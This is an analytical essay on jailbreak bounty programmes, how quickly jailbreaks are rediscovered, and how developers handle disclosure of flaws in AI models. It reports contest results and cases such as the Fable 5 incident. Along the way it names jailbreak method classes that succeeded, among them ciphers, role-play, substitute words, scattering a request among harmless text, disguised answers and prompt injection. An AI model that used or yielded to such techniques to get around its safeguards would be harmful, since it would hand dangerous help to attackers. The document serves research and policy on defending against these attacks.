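Contests with thousands of successes mostly involve attacks that are easy to find. Anthropic has paid people to look for universal jailbreaks, which are rarer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a universal jailbreak as a method that reliably gets detailed harmful answers to the vast majority of questions in a field. The paper's classifiers are separate AI models that check what the user sends and what the main model replies, and block anything that looks dangerous.

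In the first bounty, Anthropic invited 405 people to try to get past a filter and obtain answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About 183 actively participated, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more and submitting 113 reports. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, as no report contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But at least four reports contained an answer to the hardest question at that level of detail, and more than 30 contained one to the easiest.

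The strongest reports relied mainly on rephrasing a question so that it seemed harmless and on drawing out very long answers. Sharma and colleagues thought these methods exploited the scoring more than they defeated the filter. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so its resistance is a poor guide to how well a product people would want to use would resist jailbreaks.

Anthropic then opened an improved version to the public for a week in February 2025. According to Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. One had a universal jailbreak, and another had one that Anthropic judged borderline. The other two combined several jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses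 to the Test*.

The four successes in two days may have come from different jailbreaks. They could have come close together because everyone had started at the same time on the same questions, and Anthropic had announced cash prizes on the third day. Anthropic lists ciphers, role-play, substitute words and prompt injection among the methods that worked best, but doesn't say which winners used them.

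Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe later bounties on four filter systems. The table counts only answers with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's:

| Filter system | Attempts | Jailbreaks that answered six or more of eight questions | Of these, answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
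| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A cheap filter backed by a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| The version meant for everyday use | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the third system, with a lot of effort and automated tools, so the zeros don't mean that none exist. The fourth system's lead over the third is also uncertain, since at the third system's rate only 1.7 serious jailbreaks would be expected in 198,000 attempts.

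Cunningham and colleagues do not report how much the 13 jailbreaks of the first system had in common. The four that got every question answered could be one method that four people found, which would mean a high collision rate. They could also be four different methods, each found by one person, which would mean that there are many ways to jailbreak the system.

Some of the jailbreaks may have used the same methods. Tests of the first system revealed two broad classes of attack, one that scatters a forbidden request among harmless material and another that disguises the answer. If all 13 jailbreaks belonged to these classes, at least 11 of them repeated a class that someone had already found. The second system was designed to stop both classes, and its rate of serious jailbreaks per attempt was about half the first system's. A single repair had apparently stopped many differently worded attacks,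 though the two systems guarded different models and the second system's rate is based on only two jailbreaks.

Most of the attacks in another set also share one method. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses 28 jailbreaks from Anthropic's bounty, government testers and published research, and 19 of them rely on ciphers. The researchers chose these 28 to cover a range of realistic techniques, so the share isn't a collision rate. Two cipher attacks may also need different fixes.

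### How long a jailbreak takes to find

The time needed to find a jailbreak roughly indicates how soon somebody else could find one. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares tests of two leading models released six months apart. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes, using an already public weakness. Breaking the second took more than seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak. Both tests concerned biological misuse, which developers guard against most heavily.

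The tester in the ten-minute result copied a known attack, so it isn't a rediscovery. The seven-hour result is closer to what an independent attacker would face, and it is far shorter than a 90-day embargo. A novice would probably need much longer. The institute's testers have found a universal jailbreak in every system they have examined, but these figures cover models released up to October 2025.

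The difficulty of jailbreaking varies widely between topics and models. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the institute, put the time needed for a jailbreak at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Models with downloadable weights were about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research group FAR.AI in July 2026, compares the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts. A developer whose model can be jailbroken for $300 should assume that others already have a jailbreak for it, even if nobody has reported one.

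Times like these can be misleading because they usually describe successful searches. The person who found the one serious jailbreak in Anthropic's everyday version took 30 hours, but all the participants together spent about 1,736 hours. The total is a better guide to how much searching it takes to find another, although an estimate based on one success is very rough. Fifty people working 40 hours a week would reach that total in less than a week.

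Those fifty people might well find a different jailbreak. The selection effect described for software bugs probably makes them more likely than chance to find the same one, but an attacker who only wants the forbidden answer doesn't need to. If many jailbreaks give the same result, keeping one secret does little to protect users, as Schneier argued about fixing one bug among many.

### Counting duplicates directly

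Nobody appears to have published a count of duplicate jailbreak reports like the ones for browser bugs. The contests and bounties can show that people converge on the same methods and results, but not how often a jailbreak is found again within 30 or 90 days.

The results of these programmes also can't show whether people found the same attacks independently. Dziemian and colleagues note that contestants may have written similar attacks because they knew the same published techniques. The 2025 contest also paid partly for the number of successes, so a contestant who found one good template had a reason to reuse it. None of these programmes records the jailbreaks that hostile users find and keep secret.

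The organizers could measure friendly collisions with data they probably already have. They would need the date and author of every successful attack. For each attack, they could build the repair a developer would make, then rerun other people's later attacks several times each against the repaired model. Every later attack that the repair stops would count as a duplicate. A contest suits this method because the models stay the same throughout, so a quick fix can't hide a second find as it does in a bug tracker. Gray Swan could try this in the contest it relaunched in October 2026, which offers $300,000 in prizes for attacks on leading companies' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

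## Disclosing flaws in AI models

Disclosure rules for software assume that a vendor can remove a flaw and that users can then install the fix. Both assumptions may fail for a jailbreak that works on several companies' models. Some differences between models and software make a short embargo sufficient, but others leave no clear point at which to end one.

### How model flaws differ from software flaws

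Most people use the leading models over the internet, so the developer can change a hosted model or its filters for everyone at once, which leaves almost no patch gap. Outsiders can't compare the old and new filters' code, although they can send test prompts to see what the new filter blocks. An embargo on a flaw in a hosted model can therefore end soon after the fix goes live.

The developer of a hosted model may also be able to tell whether attackers already know of a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists analysis of past misuse among the company's defenses. After receiving a report, a developer could search its records for earlier uses of the same technique and shorten the embargo if it found any. Software vendors seldom have such evidence. The developer could also use these searches to estimate the hostile rediscovery rate directly, though the estimate would be too low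 if attackers had disguised their requests well.

Developers can't recall weights they have released. They can publish a safer version, but companies that run their own copies have to install it, which brings back the patch gap. An attacker can keep the old version, so an embargo that lasted until every copy was safe would never end.

Even on a hosted model, it can be hard to say when a jailbreak is fixed. In June 2026, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding, a drawback that software patches don't usually have. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

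If a filter blocks one wording of a prompt but leaves the underlying weakness, a small change may revive the attack. That is a reason to keep the exact prompt private for longer, but not to make the tester wait for a complete fix, which may never come, before publishing anything. Setting the publication date in advance, as Project Zero does, avoids arguments over whether the flaw is fixed.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) recommends withholding exact prompts even from developers, so that they can't tune a model to pass the test without making it more robust. Developers would learn in general terms how the model fails, and authorized auditors could examine the full evidence. This makes sense for a benchmark that testers want to reuse. But when a live product has a dangerous jailbreak, the developer needs the exact prompt to reproduce the problem and check the fix.

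Jailbreaks are also easier to use than most software flaws, because anyone can paste a prompt into a chat. Publishing a jailbreak's exact wording therefore gives novices an attack that only skilled people might have found on their own.

Early warnings do little to protect people from jailbreaks, because the attacker is the user and the victims may have no connection with the model. They help more against prompt injections, where the user is usually the victim and can disconnect the assistant from their email until there is a fix.

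Finally, because attacks often transfer between models, one report may concern many developers. Some will take longer than others to respond, and each additional party may leak the flaw.

### Standard reports and legal protection

In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Shayne Longpre and co-authors proposed adapting software vulnerability disclosure to general-purpose AI. Testers would report flaws in a standard format, developers would protect good-faith testers from legal action, and a shared system would send each report to all the developers it concerns.

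The follow-up, *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), shows why they wanted a standard format. It compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Most asked only for the model's name, although a developer also needs to know the version and whether the tester used the website, a direct connection or another company's product. Only two asked whether the tester had published the flaw or was about to, which developers need to know to judge how urgent a fix is.

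Testers need legal protection because looking for harmful output can break a developer's terms of use. HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes, offers standard wording in which a company promises not to sue good-faith testers, even those who bypass its technical protections. The testing must aim to avoid harm, and the tester must use the results mainly to make AI systems safer. These conditions give the company grounds to refuse protection to someone who sells a jailbreak or uses it to hurt people, though an attacker could claim to meet them.

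However, a company's promise can't override criminal law. If a model produces sexual images of children, merely possessing the evidence may be illegal. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems give guidance on this. Their open-source tool, FLARE-AI, begins with a question about such material and directs the tester to the appropriate authorities.

FLARE-AI has six required fields and lets the tester send one report to several developers, government agencies and flaw databases. It accepts any kind of AI flaw, which makes reporting easier but could overwhelm the people who receive the reports. The 2026 Gray Swan contest alone produced thousands of successful attacks, many of them similar. Developers would need to group such reports by the fix that stops the attacks. Anthropic already does something similar for software flaws by paying one bounty for several flaws with the same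 underlying cause. It also warns that it may close new reports about Claude Code's permission prompts as duplicates if a broader fix under way will cover them.

Google makes the more basic objection that disclosure programmes are the wrong solution, because repairing such flaws "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" (quoted in Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*). Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who both test models for jailbreaks, reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic built the Fable 5 filter in under three weeks, which supports them to some extent. But the filter targeted one narrow technique, so it is little evidence of how quickly a developer could repair a broad weakness.

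Developers may also have a legal reason to avoid receiving reports of flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that a written record of a risk could later help someone prove negligence. Legal protection for testers would not remove that incentive, but a duty to acknowledge reports might.

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a shared system's central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, and that small developers may struggle to connect to the system. FLARE-AI reduces the risk of theft by not storing reports centrally, but every recipient still has a copy that could be stolen.

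Adoption of *FLARE-AI* has begun, but nobody has yet measured its effect. CERT/CC staff helped write the paper, and according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the tool, released in July 2026, can send reports directly into CERT/CC's coordination process. Several organizations have promised to connect to it. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs.

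### Developers' rules for jailbreak reports

Anthropic treats jailbreaks differently depending on the subject. In its general bounty policy of May 7, 2026, Anthropic excludes jailbreaks and asks people to email them to a separate address. It supports researchers' right to publish but asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until Anthropic confirms in writing that they may. The policy sets no deadline, although Anthropic gives other vendors 30 or 45 days to fix the software flaws it reports to them. Researchers may tell other companies about similar flaws in those companies' products. Because the policy excludes jailbreaks, it is unclear whether its promise of legal protection covers people who email one.

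Anthropic has a private bounty for universal jailbreaks on weapons-related topics, and its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that participants may not disclose a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after it has been repaired. Anthropic set easier terms for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 after the June dispute with the government. Anyone can submit one through HackerOne, without payment and without signing a confidentiality agreement. They can tell other affected developers, and can publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic.

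OpenAI also separates jailbreaks from other flaws. Its public safety bounty excludes them (OpenAI, 2026) but accepts prompt injections that hijack a user's AI agent, provided they work at least half the time. This threshold can exclude attacks that are still useful to an attacker. If an injection works one time in ten and each try is independent, an attacker who sends ten emails has a 65% chance of at least one success.

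OpenAI (2026) turned a temporary biology bounty into a permanent private programme in July and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Applicants must sign a confidentiality agreement. The agreement in the April version, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications, and the full reward went only to the first person to succeed.

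Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Google users can mark an answer as unsafe, but the form has no place to describe the method. SpaceXAI provides an email address.

| Developer and programme | Does it accept jailbreaks? | Must testers keep silent? | May testers tell rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, general | Only by separate email | Until Anthropic agrees, if the policy applies | Yes, if the policy applies |
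| Anthropic, weapons | Universal ones, from accepted testers | Yes, even after a fix, unless Anthropic consents | Unclear |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 cybersecurity | Yes, from anyone | Until they agree on timing | Yes |
| OpenAI, public safety bounty | No | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| OpenAI, biology | Universal ones, from accepted testers | Yes | Unclear |
| Google, Meta and SpaceXAI | Not in their vulnerability programmes | Does not apply | Does not apply |

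None of these programmes is known to let a tester publish after a set number of days if the developer does nothing. Indefinite secrecy is hard to defend if others can find the same jailbreak. A confidentiality agreement binds only the person who signed it, so it can't stop an attacker who finds the jailbreak independently. But it can keep the finding from rival developers who could fix their own models, and from officials who want to know how well the safeguards work.

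Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping prompts and harmful answers confidential but letting testers describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a set period. They would also let testers inform governments and other affected developers. General descriptions carry some risk, as the hint about PHP2Shell showed, but the risk is smaller when the method is already well known and only its effect on a new model was unknown.

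Public records leave out most flaws in AI models. OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks from its policy on CVE records and generally doesn't reserve a CVE identifier for flaws on its own servers, because users have nothing to install. Researchers therefore can't use CVE records to estimate how often people rediscover flaws in hosted models, or how long developers take to fix them.

### Telling rivals and governments

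Leading developers share some jailbreaks privately. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* called for a process for developers to disclose serious risks and repairs to each other. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* gives jailbreaks as an example of what the agreement covers.

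Members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged collections of jailbreaks by February 2026, according to its *Progress Update*. This partly answers Longpre and colleagues, who found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. But the update includes no numbers or dates, so outsiders can't tell whether a new jailbreak reaches other members within a day or a year. In May, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer legal frameworks and protections to encourage responsible sharing.

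The forum's reach is limited. In June testimony to Congress, its director, Meserole (2026), named six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum plans to try sharing information with other AI companies.

One case shows why that limit matters. 0DIN (2026), Mozilla's bounty programme for AI flaws, lists a jailbreak that affected 12 models from Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and Mistral. Half of those developers do not belong to the forum. The jailbreak was disclosed on December 18, 2025, and 0DIN published the entry 204 days later, on July 10, 2026, rating the severity low.

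That is more than twice as long as Project Zero's deadline. The delay gave developers of hosted models plenty of time to add filters, but it couldn't make copies of the open models safe, and at least five of the 12 models have downloadable weights. The entry does not show which developers responded, so we can't tell from it whether the extra months protected anyone.

Developers may also fail to respond. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak with evidence that its model would give instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. An embargo that lasts until the developer confirms a fix will never expire if the developer doesn't respond.

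Some researchers publish without notifying developers. *ADVERSA* (2026) reports jailbreaks of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that used familiar tactics, such as presenting a request as academic work. The researchers withheld the exact prompts but did not notify the three companies before publication, reasoning that the tactics were already public. Embargoing a well-known tactic would achieve little, but a private report could still have shown each company where its defenses failed.

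Governments increasingly learn of jailbreaks too, and the consequences are harder to predict. Davies and his colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute test safeguards with several leading developers. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that on June 9, the day Anthropic released Fable 5, Davies announced in general terms that his team had jailbroken it within hours. It also cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had called US officials about his company's findings.

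On June 12, the government restricted foreigners' access to Fable 5 and its less guarded counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't immediately check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, and Fable 5 did not return until July 1. Anthropic reported that several weaker models, including some from other companies, could identify the same software vulnerabilities. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers little they couldn't already get. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it named the models, so others can check.

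Anthropic is drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to use and how easily others can obtain it. The scale is meant to guide how urgently developers respond, but a high total score would not by itself justify a long embargo. Publishing a jailbreak does more harm if it is easy to use, which favors secrecy, but secrecy achieves less if others can easily find the jailbreak.

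Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organization to grade reports and notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at once, under a limited embargo. It would also publish how long each model's developer takes to repair jailbreaks. The organization would need strict limits on who receives the jailbreak prompts. Its records would give anyone setting an embargo the repair times they need.

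### How much time secrecy buys

The exposure formula can also estimate what an embargo on a model flaw achieves. With fix time *F* and a constant hostile rediscovery rate *r*, keeping a jailbreak secret until the fix, instead of publishing it immediately, saves on average

(1 − e^(−*rF*)) / *r* days

However long the fix takes, this can't exceed 1/*r*, the average time an attacker needs to find the jailbreak. At RAND's software rate that limit is about 17 years, so the fix time is what matters. For jailbreaks the limit may be much lower. Nobody has measured it, so the table assumes an average of 30 days, along with invented fix times:

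| Case | Fix time | Exposure if published immediately | Exposure with secrecy | Days saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, quick filter | 14 days | 14 days | 2.8 days | 11.2 |
| Hosted model, retraining | 90 days | 90 days | 61.5 days | 28.5 |
| Open-weight model | Never | No limit | No limit | 30 |

Secrecy is most useful for a hosted model that needs only a filter, because secrecy then removes 80% of the exposure. The 14 days are realistic for an urgent case, since Anthropic had its Fable 5 filter ready within 18 days of the government's order. The tester should stay silent until the filter is live and has stopped reworded versions of the attack, which should usually take days or a few weeks. The tester can then publish a general description, but should keep the exact prompt private while other developers repair their hosted models.

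If the developer has to retrain the model, secrecy removes only about a third of the exposure. The first 60 days of secrecy account for 26 of the 28.5 days of exposure it prevents. By then, there is an 86% chance that an attacker has found the jailbreak. A temporary filter would therefore help more than a longer embargo, even if it blocked some harmless requests. If no acceptable filter exists, about two months of secrecy is reasonable under these assumptions. After that, the tester can describe the weakness without publishing a prompt that novices could copy.

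These periods would be much shorter if attackers needed only three days on average to find the jailbreak. Secrecy would then save about three days in all three cases, nearly all of them in the first week. The true benefit may be even smaller, because the formula counts only the days when attackers have this particular jailbreak. If a model is easy to jailbreak, attackers can probably find another jailbreak that works just as well.

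Keeping a jailbreak for an open-weight model secret can delay misuse of the released copies, but it can't get them fixed. The delay may not help much, because someone with the weights can also train the model to stop refusing. An embargo still makes sense if companies that host the model can add filters, or if the same jailbreak works on other developers' hosted models. It should last only as long as those companies need to respond, probably a few weeks, and not until the open model's developer releases a new version. If nobody can add a filter, there is little reason to delay a general warning, though publishing the prompt would still help novices. A warning about a prompt injection should come even earlier, because companies that run the open model as an agent can limit what it reads and does.
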